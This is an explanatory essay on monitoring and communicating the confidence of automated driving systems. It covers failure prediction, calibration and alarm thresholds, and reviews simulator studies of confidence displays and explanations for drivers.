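Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion*, trained models on disengagements, when a BMW test car handed back control or its driver stepped in. One model used camera images to identify difficult scenes, such as crowded intersections, and another detected sudden changes in the car's motion, which tend to come just before a failure. Averaging the two models' probabilities predicted failures seven seconds ahead with more than 85 per cent accuracy and a 20 per cent false positive rate, on 14 hours of driving. The method can recognise only the kinds of situation it has been trained on, according to the Technical University of Munich's *New early warning system for self-driving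 cars* (2021).

### What the car is uncertain about

A single confidence figure doesn't show which part of the driving task is in doubt. Roughly speaking, driving software detects what is around the car, predicts how other road users will move, and then chooses a manoeuvre. It can go wrong at any of these stages, and the supervisor can do more about some errors than others.

When a level 2 system's perception is uncertain, the driver can check the road. If the display shows that the car has lost the left lane line, the driver can look for the line. But much of this uncertainty doesn't affect the drive. The software may be unable to distinguish a bin from a post box behind a fence, and reporting that would waste the driver's attention.

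Doubts about what other people will do are harder for the supervisor to act on. If a cyclist ahead might turn or go straight on, the supervisor often can't tell which either. The sensible response is to slow down and leave room, which the car can do by itself, so the supervisor mainly needs to know about such cases when the car won't respond.

Doubt about the manoeuvre is the most useful kind to show a supervisor, because it bears directly on whether to take over. A level 3 user who is reading is in no position to check a lane line, but can put the book down on learning that the car may not get through the roadworks ahead. A level 2 driver would also benefit from knowing the cause of the doubt, since it tells them where to look. De Campos and colleagues identify the cause in a simple way, by recording the condition with the lowest coefficient as the reason for a low score.

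Uncertainty in perception is hard to translate into uncertainty about the manoeuvre, because a small error in one place can matter more than a large one elsewhere. For example, misplacing a lane line by half a metre matters more when a lorry is alongside.

### Calibration

Whatever its source, a confidence figure should mean what it appears to mean. A system is calibrated if, among all the occasions when it reports 90 per cent confidence, it succeeds on 90 per cent of them. The usual measure of how far a system falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, testers sort the cases into groups, or bins, by stated confidence, and then compare each bin's average confidence with its actual success rate:

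ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, N is the total number of cases, a_b is the bin's success rate and c_b is its average stated confidence. The ECE is the average gap between success rate and stated confidence across all bins, weighted by the number of cases in each. A perfectly calibrated system has an ECE of 0.

Suppose a car displays 90 per cent confidence on each of 1,000 road segments and handles 820 of them correctly. The gap is |0.82 − 0.90| = 0.08, and if these are the only segments, the ECE is also 0.08. A supervisor who trusted the display would expect 100 failures but get 180. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if the true success rate were 90 per cent and the segments were independent, the number of successes would usually be within about 20 of 900.

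If we add another 1,000 segments that the car rates at 60 per cent, and it handles 680 of them correctly, average confidence and the overall success rate are both 75 per cent. The car looks perfectly calibrated on average, although it is overconfident on half of the segments and underconfident on the other half. The ECE is still 0.08 because the formula averages the absolute gaps in each bin, so the errors cannot cancel out.

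An engineer can often reduce the ECE without improving the car. The simplest way is to relabel the first group, so that the display shows 82 per cent wherever it used to show 90. On the same data, that group's error falls to zero. But suppose that half of those segments were dry and half were wet, and that the car handled 480 of the 500 dry ones correctly (96 per cent) and 340 of the 500 wet ones (68 per cent). The display shows 82 per cent for both. That figure is calibrated, but it doesn't help the driver decide when to watch more closely. A useful signal must also separate the situations the car handles well from those it handles badly, and AUROC measures how well it does this.

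Calibration matters most when another decision depends directly on the confidence estimate. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes using calibrated uncertainty estimates during flight to decide whether a camera-based landing aid is available. It borrows a method from satellite navigation, where receivers check whether redundant measurements agree. If the uncertainty estimates were too low, the landing aid would remain available when it should not.

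Methods that calibrate one kind of perception may not work for another. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found that two training methods designed for 2D images had limited success in improving the calibration of 3D object detection, where traffic cones and barriers crowd together and some object types are much rarer than others. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that its method has a lower ECE than most competing methods as images become more corrupted, but its image tests used general-purpose benchmarks, not road scenes.

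### From a score to a prompt

Even with a good confidence score, a designer has to choose the threshold at which the system interrupts the driver. Because trouble is rare, most of those interruptions may be false alarms.

Suppose 20 of 10,000 one-minute segments of driving, about 167 hours in total, need an intervention. A monitor with a loose threshold catches 90 per cent of the 20 and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other 9,980. With a stricter threshold, it catches 70 per cent of the 20 and gives a false alarm in 0.5 per cent of the others.

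| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions caught | 18 | 14 |
| Interventions missed | 2 | 6 |
| False alarms | about 499 | about 50 |
| False alarms per hour | about 3 | about 0.3 |
| Share of prompts that are right | about 3.5% | about 22% |

The loose setting correctly stays silent in about 95 per cent of ordinary minutes, yet only about one in 29 of its prompts is justified. Ordinary minutes outnumber problem minutes by 499 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces far more false prompts than justified ones. The rate of 20 problem minutes in 10,000 is invented, but not unreasonably low. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* found that openpilot came within a tenth of a second of a collision in about one of every 10,000 ten-second simulations, equivalent to about six times in 10,000 minutes.

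A supervisor would find the 20 per cent false positive rate that Kuhn and colleagues accepted much harder to tolerate. In the constructed case, it would produce 1,996 false alarms, or about 12 an hour. The comparison is rough because Kuhn and colleagues classified short sequences, not whole minutes, but it shows why 85 per cent accuracy is not enough on its own to make a warning usable.

Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one catches four more interventions but adds about 449 false alarms, or 112 for each extra catch. That would be worthwhile if a false alarm only made the driver glance at the road, since any of the four could be a crash, but drivers may stop responding to prompts that are nearly always wrong. The loose setting catches 18 interventions and the strict one 14, so the loose setting loses its advantage if drivers respond to its prompts less than 78 per cent as often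 as they would to the stricter ones.

At level 2, the strict threshold is easier to justify, at least for an audible alarm, because the driver should be watching anyway and may catch some of the six misses unaided. The loose threshold could still control something less intrusive, such as a gradual change in an always-on display.

At level 3 nobody may be watching the road, so nobody may catch what the monitor misses. That favours the loose threshold, but three false alarms an hour would defeat much of the purpose of level 3 for a driver who wants to read. The loose threshold also still misses two cases in 167 hours. Adjusting the threshold only exchanges misses for false alarms, so if neither setting is acceptable, the car needs a better monitor or is not ready for level 3 on those roads.

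### How well current monitors do

Both settings in the constructed case are optimistic compared with recent results from real driving. In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected recordings from ordinary drivers using level 2 assistance and tested how well various models could predict takeovers up to three seconds ahead. When they allowed one false alarm per hour, the best model predicted 28 per cent of takeovers.

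Even that figure overstates the model's value as an early warning. Its inputs included the pedals and steering, so much of the time it was detecting a takeover that the driver had already begun. When Wang and colleagues withheld those inputs and cut off the recordings at least a second before the driver acted, the share of takeovers caught fell to at most 2 per cent. Longer recordings, video of the driver and more elaborate models made little difference.

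One study recovered the predictions that openpilot's driving model makes about its own disengagement and compared them with those of a simpler statistical model on the same data. It used average precision, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over all thresholds. Openpilot's predictions scored 0.293 and the statistical model's scored 0.771, while guessing would score about 0.12. The comparison covered only five test drives, and the statistical model had the benefit of the pedal and steering signals.

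Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied cars closing on the vehicle ahead. Their monitor compares how fast the gap is closing with what a model of human braking would produce in the same situation, assuming that drivers take over when the assistance brakes later than they would. With false alarms in 5.3 per cent of the periods without a disengagement, it detected 48 per cent of 308 disengagements, with a median warning of 1.25 seconds. It gave at least one second's warning for only 29 per cent of the 308. Raising the false alarm rate to 11.6 per cent increased the share detected to 58 per cent but did not lengthen the median warning. Drivers often need more than 1.25 seconds to take over, so a warning of this kind is too late for anyone who isn't already watching.

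These studies predict what drivers do, not when the car fails. Drivers switch off the assistance to leave a motorway or because they feel like driving, and neither could be predicted from the car's performance. The 2 per cent figure therefore doesn't prove that failures are unpredictable. It does point to a problem with training models on past disengagements, because they learn the driver's habits and caution along with the car's weaknesses.

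Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, avoided this problem by defining failure from the car's output. They counted a failure when the path planned by a model called VAD strayed more than 2 metres, on average, from a human driver's path, or hit another road user that the human had avoided. By this standard, 31 per cent of the moments they tested were failures. A monitor that used only the planned path, the navigation command and the car's own motion reached an AUROC of 0.900. Adding data from inside the planning network did not improve the score, so people without access to a system's inner workings may still be able to monitor it well.

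Setting aside the riskiest fifth of those moments reduced the failure rate among the rest from 31 to 17 per cent. By the arithmetic in the previous section, the monitor caught about 57 per cent of failures, and about 89 per cent of its warnings were correct. That second figure could be so high only because failures were so common in this test. If the failure rate were 20 in 10,000, a much smaller share of the same monitor's warnings would be correct.

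The results also depended heavily on what counted as a failure. When Advani and colleagues defined failure as a planned path that would bring the car within a metre of another road user, every monitor scored only about 0.70, although this is the kind of failure a supervisor would most want to know about. When they defined it as heading in the wrong direction, the best monitor scored 0.925. However, the monitors had mostly learned to tell bends from straight roads, and within sharp bends, where most of these errors occurred, they were all close to guessing. These results all came from recorded drives, in which the planner never controlled a car and other road users could not react to it.

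### Confident and wrong

A system's confidence can be most misleading when conditions are unfamiliar. A network trained to recognise cars, lorries and cyclists must divide its score among those labels, even when the object is none of them. It learns boundaries between the labels and gives low scores mainly to examples near a boundary. An object unlike anything in the training data can fall far from every boundary, so the network can label it wrongly with high confidence.

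Objects that the software misses are a further problem, because a detector attaches confidence only to what it detects. The Tesla in the 2016 Florida crash did not detect the trailer, so a display could not have marked the trailer as low-confidence. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a detector whose errors were mostly missed objects when it was tested on a different set of road images from the one it was trained on.

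Recalibration does not solve this. In one fog experiment that the same paper discusses, recalibration improved the confidence figures, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. The threshold came from ordinary validation data, so it could not guarantee any particular miss rate in fog. Likewise, the monitor in the constructed case above catches 90 per cent of interventions on the roads where engineers measured it, but it could catch far fewer on a different kind of road.

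Monitors that look for novelty, which are meant to deal with unfamiliar conditions, are also unreliable, because unusual scenes are often harmless and dangerous ones can look ordinary. Advani and colleagues scored how unusual each scene was for the planning model, and the scores predicted its failures no better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.500 and 0.526. Novelty scores did better for a second model, which maps lanes, with AUROCs of up to 0.729.

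Adding monitors reduces silent failures but cannot eliminate them. Any monitor computes its warning from a set of signals, so if a safe scene and a dangerous one produce the same signals, it must respond to both in the same way. A second type of sensor, such as radar alongside a camera, will distinguish some of these pairs but not others. Norman ran into a version of this difficulty when he concluded that a machine would have to monitor its own monitoring.

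A supervisor can therefore infer less from the absence of a prompt than it might seem. With the strict threshold, in the conditions where engineers tested it, about 1 in 1,650 minutes without a prompt needs an intervention, compared with 1 in 500 minutes overall. In unfamiliar conditions, the rate is unknown. A designer can honestly label the quiet state "no problem detected", but a green light could suggest that the road is safe, which the monitor cannot establish.

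## Showing confidence, and how often

A designer with a usable confidence estimate still has to choose how to present it to the supervisor. The estimate could appear as a number, a bar, a face, a colour, a sound or a vibration. It could apply to the whole car or to one spot on the road, and it could update continuously or appear only when it crosses a threshold. Researchers have been comparing these options since at least 2006, nearly always in simulators and with a few dozen participants per study. Many describe their displays as showing uncertainty, which is the inverse of confidence.

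### Pilots and ice

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail call for nearly opposite responses, and a pilot who picks the wrong one can stall the plane. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether a decision aid for icing would work better if pilots could see its confidence. Thirty instructor pilots flew 28 approaches each in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw a continually updated display of its current confidence and how that confidence had changed over time.

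The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and when their first response wasn't working, they were more likely to reverse it. The reversals matter most for a supervisor, because a display of low or falling confidence gives a pilot a reason to doubt the aid on a particular approach, which an overall figure cannot do.

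Another icing experiment, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared three groups of nine pilots. One group had no aid, one had a status display, which reports the condition, and one had a command display, which gives instructions. Accurate information from either display helped, but pilots given inaccurate information did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display. For cars, this favours giving drivers status information rather than instructions, at least when there is time to think.

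### Numbers, bars, faces and colours

When interventions are rare, a confidence percentage changes little even if the risk rises sharply. In the constructed case above, 20 of every 10,000 minutes need an intervention, so an accurate display would read 99.8 per cent for an average minute. If heavy rain made trouble ten times as likely, the display would read 98 per cent, and few people would stop reading a book because of that. The designer could stretch the scale so that the display reads 60 per cent in the rain, but the figure would no longer be a probability, and a driver who took it for one would badly misjudge the car. A symbol or a bar with a few levels can show the change without a figure that looks like a probability.

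In one of two driving studies from 2013 that tried symbols, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath put a schematic face with an uncertain expression on the instrument panel whenever the situation was unclear. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) report in *Automation Transparency* that this increased the time to collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course or speed. Drivers who saw the face were also more likely to recognise that the automation could fail, according to Gaspar, Shull and colleagues (2019) in *Using Human-Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Vehicles*.

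Helldin, Falkman and colleagues showed the system's confidence with seven bars instead of a face. Kunze and colleagues report that drivers with the bars spent longer looking away from the road and working on other tasks than drivers without them, yet took over faster when they had to. This is close to how drivers who are allowed to look away should behave if they rely on the system appropriately.

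Kunze and colleagues wanted to show more levels of confidence than a face can convey, because people find small differences between expressions hard to read. They chose an animated heartbeat with a number beside it because a person's heart speeds up under stress. The heartbeat rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute as simulated fog cut visibility from about a kilometre to about 90 metres. Thirty-four people rode for 20 minutes in a simulated level 3 car while doing a visual search task on a tablet, some with the heartbeat and some without. At the end, the car approached a stopped vehicle and issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would have collided.

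Drivers with the heartbeat took over more safely. Their minimum time to collision averaged 2.8 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for the others, and they swerved less sharply. When the experimenters froze the simulation partway through and asked about the surrounding traffic, the heartbeat group answered more questions correctly. As the fog thickened, their trust in the car fell, while the other group's trust stayed the same.

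The experiment only partly confirms the 2013 results. Takeovers were again safer, but the heartbeat group's first action on the controls was not significantly faster (2.1 seconds against 2.4). The humanlike signal also did not raise trust when the car was performing well, as Kunze and colleagues had expected from Beller's results.

The test conditions also favored the display. The car failed only once, after the heartbeat had been at its maximum for 40 seconds, and no participant experienced a false alarm or a failure without warning. Real monitors are much less accurate, and the results from the icing pilots who received wrong information suggest that a bad signal can be worse than none.

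A display can also show confidence through colour. In *Design Guidelines for Reliability Communication in Autonomous Vehicles*, Faltaous, Baumann and colleagues (2018) had 20 people check sums and memorise letters on a tablet in a simulated car with roughly level 2 or 3 automation. The car overtook slower vehicles and sometimes misjudged the manoeuvre. A strip of 30 lights above the tablet showed one colour at a time, on a scale from red to green, and changed every second. Seventy per cent of participants found it hard to tell the shades apart. They saw only red, yellow and green, and read red as an urgent request to take over, yellow as a warning and green as "all good".

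Faltaous and colleagues relied on questionnaires and interviews, so their study offers impressions rather than measurements. They also kept the colours in a high or low range for long stretches regardless of how the car was driving, so participants had good reason to be confused. Participants reported more trust in the car when the strip was reddish, the opposite of what would be expected.

In a sorting task reported in *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, Kunze (2019) found that people consistently ordered changes of hue, and some kinds of animation, from low to high uncertainty. But ranking shades with full attention is easier than reading a single shade at a glance between two sums. The heartbeat display had four main settings, and trust and work on the tablet task both rose step by step as visibility improved, so three or four levels seem usable.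 Helldin's seven bars also helped, but drivers may not have needed all seven. Colour shouldn't be the only cue, since some drivers cannot tell red from green.

### One value for the car, or a place on the road

In a simulator study with 60 drivers, Gaspar and colleagues tested a display that showed both the car's confidence and the reason it had dropped. Five seconds before a takeover request, as the car began to lose track of a lane line, a confidence bar shrank and turned from green to yellow, and the right-hand line vanished from the road symbol above it. A driver can check the symbol against the road. They compared this display with a version that added sound and with a plain symbol that changed only at the request. In their abstract, they don't say which display worked best, and they stress how complex it is to re-engage a driver who has disengaged.

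A vibrating belt can indicate direction by where it vibrates. In *Feeling Uncertain* (Driessen, 2019), 14 people wore a belt with 16 small motors while driving by hand (level 0) at about 120 km/h on a simulated motorway. Fog hid everything more than 33 metres away, roughly one second's travel. When the simulated sensors could identify another vehicle's lane, a motor on that side of the waist vibrated, more strongly as the time to collision dropped below nine seconds. In a tunnel, the sensors could detect a vehicle beyond 33 metres but not identify its lane, so the vibration swept back and forth across all the directions where the vehicle might be.

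Driessen compared three versions, using encounters with slow vehicles ahead.

| What the belt did | Lowest time to collision, on average |
|---|---|
| Stayed silent until it knew the lane | 1.24 seconds |
| Swept across the possible lanes, then pointed | 2.59 seconds |
| Knew the lane throughout and pointed | 3.9 seconds |

Early but vague information gave drivers about half the extra margin that early and exact information would have given. This is a good argument against the common engineering habit of suppressing any detection that falls below a confidence threshold. It is weaker evidence for showing where the uncertainty is, because the sweeping belt also warned drivers earlier than the silent one, and a belt that simply buzzed at nine seconds might have done nearly as well. Drivers did use the direction roughly, though, since the sweep shifted their gaze towards the mirrors when a vehicle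 came from behind in the fog.

On a usefulness scale from −2 to 2, drivers rated the uncertain belt 0.16 in rain light enough to see through and 1.37 in the foggy tunnel. In the rain, they had less need for the car's imprecise information about a vehicle they could see clearly. Driessen considered switching the belt off in such conditions, but a driver who felt nothing could not tell whether the car had detected no danger or the belt was off because visibility was good. One driver found the sweep very intuitive, another could never tell whether the belt was signalling uncertainty or was just vague, and a third said they would "probably be tempted to drive faster" with it.

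More detailed displays can increase the driver's workload. Kunze tested displays that showed separate uncertainties for separate driving functions and concluded that designers need to watch this effect. As a remedy, he proposed augmented reality, which overlays the information on the driver's view of the road. This would show each uncertainty where the driver can check it, but the sorting task described above tested only how people rank the symbols, not how they drive with them.

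### Eyes, ears and skin

The safety results don't show how much attention and effort the heartbeat display required. Before the takeover request, drivers spent about 12 per cent of their time looking at it. They reported more effort than the other group and, according to Kunze and colleagues, particularly disliked having to keep checking for changes. The screen flashed red for half a second whenever the heart rate went up, but drivers who were looking elsewhere could miss it. The heartbeat group also completed fewer search tasks, even in clear weather, when there was nothing to report.

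Kunze then designed a peripheral display, which people can take in without looking straight at it, and compared it with the heartbeat display in another simulator study. Drivers glanced at the peripheral display less and reported less effort, while the benefits to driving and trust remained. Of all the designs here, it comes closest to the feedback Norman asked for, which informs without intruding.

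Sound and vibration don't require the supervisor to look at anything. In a virtual reality simulation with 34 people, *Communication of Uncertainty Information in Cooperative, Automated Driving* (2023) compared visual, auditory and vibrating signals of the car's confidence with no signal. Sound and vibration improved the participants' experience, trust and feeling of safety. People also did less of their other task when the car communicated its confidence in critical situations. This finding is more useful because it concerns behaviour, whereas a feeling of safety is welcome only if the car is in fact safe.

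Older research on warnings supports the same conclusion. Faltaous and colleagues cite a 2006 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies and found that adding touch or sound to a visual signal improved performance by roughly 0.4 of a standard deviation, a small to moderate gain. They also cite a 2001 study of travel information systems in which drivers rated visual messages as more work than spoken ones or a combination of the two.

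But people don't want a car that talks or vibrates constantly. The participants whom Faltaous and colleagues interviewed asked for something other than a visual signal, because their eyes were already busy, but also thought a visual signal would be the least annoying on a long journey. These answers are compatible because a light can stay on for hours without bothering anyone, while a sound works best if it is rare. Participants also wanted to distinguish the running report from a takeover request, which they couldn't do easily if both used the same kind of beep. Faltaous and colleagues therefore recommend visual signals for the running report and sound or touch for takeover requests.

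Bazilinskyy, Larsson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Continuous auditory feedback on the status of adaptive cruise control* that assistance systems in trucks typically use binary (on/off) sounds. In their title, they ask whether truck drivers would find continuous sound acceptable. This is a fair question because truck drivers spend the whole working day in the cab, but a simulator session of an hour or two can provide little evidence to answer it.

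### Continuous display or warning at a threshold

Norman claimed that continual feedback would serve people better than alarms. Most experiments so far don't test this claim, because they compare a display with no display. Even if a continuous display is better than none, it could still be worse than a well-timed alarm.

The closest work is on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead and leaves the steering to the driver (level 1). In *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, Seppelt and Lee (2006) designed a display that shows how close the system is to the limits of what it can handle. A yellow shape on a small dashboard screen represents the relation between the two vehicles. The display needs no estimate of the probability of failure, so calibration is not an issue.

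| What the driver sees | What it means |
|---|---|
| The shape sinks | The gap to the vehicle ahead, in seconds, is shrinking |
| It grows taller | The time to collision is falling |
| It grows wider | The car is closing faster |
| It changes from a triangle to a trapezoid | The vehicle ahead is now pulling away |
| It crosses the dashed reference lines | Cruise control has reached a limit, such as the hardest it can brake |
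| It fades from yellow to grey | Rain is weakening the radar |
| It freezes, then jumps | The radar lost the vehicle ahead for a moment |

Seppelt and Lee tested the display with 24 drivers, only some of whom had it. In heavy traffic, the vehicle ahead sometimes braked harder than cruise control could match. Drivers with the display had no collisions, while the others had five. Drivers with the display also braked after about the same delay however severe the failure was, while the others took longer to brake as the failures grew longer. The experimenters had not told anyone what the reference lines meant, so drivers seem to have learned a good deal just from watching.

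The timing of drivers' interventions suggests that the display had a more modest benefit. Seppelt and Lee sorted the interventions into safe and unsafe groups, using measures such as the time to collision. In traffic, drivers with the display made 16 safe and 35 unsafe interventions, while drivers without it made 6 safe and 31 unsafe ones. So the display added early interventions without reducing the number of late ones. In rain it made no measurable difference to braking, probably because few people used cruise control. The test drives could also contain 44 failures in 20 minutes, which gave drivers far more practice at reading the display than a real car would.

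In *Keeping the driver in the loop*, Seppelt and Lee (2019) studied 48 drivers using cruise control in a simulator. The first experiment compared warnings at the moment of failure with continuous information about the system's state relative to its limits. Drivers with continuous information relied on the system more appropriately, understood it better and more often acted before a failure. A second experiment compared visual, auditory and combined versions, and the combined version worked best. Seppelt and Lee concluded that cars should inform drivers about their situation, not just alert them to failures. The study is the most direct support for Norman's position.

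This support applies to level 1, though. Someone who is steering has to look ahead anyway and will glance past a dashboard display many times a minute. Someone reading at level 3 has to stop reading to look at it, which the heartbeat study shows is tiring. People may also habituate to the display. Kunze and colleagues cite a 2017 simulator study in which people who monitored a visual uncertainty display for a long time began to miss changes in it. Bainbridge would have expected this, since a display that hardly ever changes gives people one more uneventful thing to watch.

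Alarms also lose their effect when many of them are false. Faltaous and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment in which about 90 per cent of people responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. If drivers did the same with the strict monitor constructed above, whose prompts are right 22 per cent of the time, they would ignore nearly four prompts in five, including most of the real ones. An ambient light that brightens by mistake disturbs the driver much less than a false alarm does, and drivers may be slower to stop trusting it.

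Updating at intervals is a possible compromise, but the interval matters. The light strip changed every second, which confused people, and they had no use for most of the changes. Faltaous and colleagues suggest updating slowly while the drive is stable and quickly when it becomes risky, and their participants did ask for real-time information in risky situations. But a display that changes fastest when the driver has least time to read it seems a poor choice. It would be simpler to change the display only when confidence moves to a new level and stays there for a few seconds.

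Norman is therefore mostly right about what supervisors need, which is to learn of trouble while it is developing. He is less clearly right that this information should be "continual". His imaginary first officer speaks up when the control wheel has been turning for a while, rather than reciting its position every second, and the captain can hear him while looking at something else. A dashboard gauge is more continuous, but it doesn't alert the driver when trouble is developing, and the driver has to look at it.

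### When a confidence value slows the driver down

Showing confidence can also make people slower to decide. *Can you rely on me?* (Peintner, Manger and Riener, 2022) studied cooperative driving, in which the car asks the driver for help with one decision and otherwise keeps driving. The 49 participants rode in a simulated car that could not reliably predict what a pedestrian would do, and they could choose to stop or drive through. They took longer to choose when the car showed its intended decision with a confidence value, and longest when the value was low. They also trusted the system less and found it less usable than a version without the value.

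This seems to contradict the heartbeat study, where drivers with the display were no slower to act. Timing probably explains the difference. The displayed heartbeat had been racing for 40 seconds before drivers had to act, so they could use the information in advance. Peintner and colleagues' participants had to interpret the confidence value while making a decision. A driver who sees "stop, 55 per cent" has to judge the pedestrian, evaluate the car's assessment, and decide whether to trust that assessment or their own.

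A slower decision can be safer. If the car proposes to drive through, a driver who takes an extra second to look at the pedestrian may prevent an accident. The instructor pilots benefited from a display that gave them reason to reconsider. It is also reasonable to trust a car less when it has just reported low confidence.

Delay is harmful when the car keeps moving towards the hazard while the driver thinks. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres a second, towards a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. If the driver decides in 1.5 seconds, the car travels 21 metres before braking and another 14 while braking, and stops about 5 metres short of the pedestrian. If the driver takes a second longer, the car travels 35 metres before braking and hits the pedestrian at about 39 km/h.

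The remedy is mostly to change how the car behaves. If it slows down by itself as soon as its confidence drops, a driver who hesitates loses only a little time. The car should then ask the driver to confirm only the riskier option of driving on. Where that isn't possible, it should show its confidence value early or not at all, because a driver seven seconds from a collision needs to know where the stopped vehicle is, and the car's confidence no longer matters.

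### What to show at level 2 and at level 3

The level 2 driver is supposed to watch the road at all times, which rules out anything that takes 12 per cent of their attention away from it. The best-supported choice is a peripheral signal near the line of sight, with three or four levels and no percentage. It should change as the car approaches its limits, early enough for the driver to act before the car reaches them, and a sound or vibration should follow only at a strict threshold. If there is room for more, the most useful addition is to show what the car has lost track of, such as a lane line. These recommendations are extrapolated from cruise control at level 1 and automated driving at level 3, and level 2 itself has had less direct testing.

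Showing high confidence needs particular care at level 2. Drivers in Helldin's study looked away for longer when they could see how well the car was performing. That is a good result when drivers are allowed to look away, but at level 2 they must keep watching the road. A display that stays green for an hour can encourage them to check their messages. It would be safer for the display to be neutral by default and change only to signal concern.

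At level 3 the user may be reading, and will either miss a signal that appears only on the dashboard or have to keep checking it. Putting the signal beside the book or tablet isn't enough, because people complained that the light strip above the tablet was outside their focus, and one said that looking straight at the road was easier. A peripheral signal should show the current confidence level, and a gentle sound or vibration should mark a lasting drop. The heartbeat results suggest that some tens of seconds of raised uncertainty are enough to bring people's attention back to the road before a takeover request.

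The takeover request should then look, sound and feel unlike everything before it, and leave the confidence value out.

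## Explaining actions to people without expertise

A confidence signal can show a supervisor that the car is having difficulty, but not why it has just braked. To learn why, the supervisor needs an explanation, meaning a statement of what the car did or will do, and the reason, in terms the supervisor can use. The people who write a driving system's messages usually know how it works, but few supervisors do.

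### What people imagine is inside the car

In *I Drive — You Trust*, Wiegand, Schmidmaier and colleagues (2019) compared the mental models of experts and non-experts in order to design an explanation for cars at level 4 or 5. Using eight interviews and a study with 16 people, they started from the ordinary user's mental model and added only the most important parts of the expert's. The resulting screen had up to nine elements, including the objects the car had recognised, their predicted movement, the car's own predicted movement and the range of its sensors. The detected objects and their predicted movement mattered most for understanding a situation. Participants' situation awareness rose significantly after they saw the explanation. The study was small, but the result is plausible, because someone who sees a cyclist on the screen with an arrow pointing into the car's path can work out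 why the car slowed without knowing how it made the prediction.

Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, collected questions from lay people. In their first study, 17 people watched six half-minute films shot through the windscreen of a car. A human was driving, but the participants were told that the car was driving itself. They typed more than 300 questions to the car, and a hidden researcher typed the answers using experts' notes on each film.

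| What people were trying to do | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the car's status and surroundings | 15.5% | "Are your sensors working?" |
| Diagnose what had happened | 18.5% | "Did the rain affect your braking ability?" |
| Challenge a decision | 18.5% | "Why did you advance when there was a car in front of us?" |
| Decide whether to trust the car again | 23.9% | "Was there any damage to the vehicle?" |
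| Find out what the car can do and how it works | 23.3% | "Can you normally see what the road signs say?" |

Four of the six films showed a crash or a near-crash, which inflated the share of questions about damage and blame. After uneventful films, people had few questions or none.

Participants addressed the car as if it were a single driver who sees things and makes decisions, whereas an engineer thinks of separate stages, from detecting objects to choosing a manoeuvre. One participant asked, "Is the lighting good for you to see?" An engineer could not answer yes or no, because darkness affects a camera but not a radar.

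Molaei and her co-authors also gave 83 people a quiz about automated cars. More than three-quarters knew that these cars can detect stop signs, but fewer than a quarter knew how a car represents the image of one. Nobody agreed that an automated car can recognise a vehicle stopped in front of it, perhaps because they had all just watched a handful of crashes and near-crashes. A supervisor doesn't need to know how the car represents images, but the mistake about stopped vehicles matters more because it concerns what the car can do.

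*Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, a review by Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024), similarly distinguishes explanations of the driving situation, which are for users, from explanations of algorithms and sensor data, which are for engineers. The supervisor needs the kind meant for users, but its content has to come from the kind meant for engineers.

### What, why or both

The best-known experiment on the content of these messages is by Koo and colleagues (2015). Its messages described the car's behaviour ("how"), gave the reason for it ("why") or did both. As Wiegand and colleagues summarise the results, drivers who heard only how the car was behaving drove poorly. Drivers preferred hearing the reason, and drove better with it. Those who heard both drove most safely, but also had more negative feelings.

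The poor result for "how" messages is easy to understand, since a driver can already feel the car braking. A message that repeats this takes up attention without adding information, while "obstacle ahead" gives the driver something to look for. It is harder to decide whether to give both messages together. A carmaker concerned with comfort would give only the reason, but safe driving should matter more for a supervisor, which favors giving both. Even so, drivers who dislike the combined messages may turn them off.

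People often want to know why the car did not do something else. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which "why not" explanations improved people's understanding more than the other types tested. Many of the challenges in the table above are in effect "why not" questions, since asking why the car advanced implies that it should have waited. These explanations are especially useful when the car does nothing, for example when it stays behind a slow lorry because a motorcycle is coming up in the next lane.

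### A car slows in fog near road works

Suppose a level 3 car is travelling at 80 km/h in fog, 600 metres from some road works, and begins to slow down. Its log might contain this invented line:

`v=80 v_target=50 | limit_roadworks=50 limit_fog=70 | dist_roadworks=600 | lane_left=0.41 lane_right=0.44 | request=0`

An automated car is driving through road works in fog. Its software allows 50 km/h for the road works and 70 km/h for the fog, so it limits the car to 50. It has low confidence in both lane lines but has not yet issued a takeover request. A person who has just looked up from a book could not work out the software's decision from these details, although an engineer could.

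A poor message would be "Speed adjusted due to environmental conditions." A usable one would be "Slowing to 50 for road works. Fog is hiding the lane lines. You may have to drive in 30 seconds, so get ready."

| Supervisor's question | Log line | Poor message | Usable message |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the car doing? | Slowing from 80 to 50 | Changing speed, up or down | Slowing to 50 |
| Why? | Road works, which set a lower limit than the fog | Something outside the car | Road works |
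| What will it do next? | No answer | No answer | It may hand over in 30 seconds |
| How sure is it? | 0.41 and 0.44 for the lane lines | No answer | Not very, because fog is hiding the lane lines |
| What must I do now? | Nothing yet, for a reader who knows the code | No answer | Get ready to drive |

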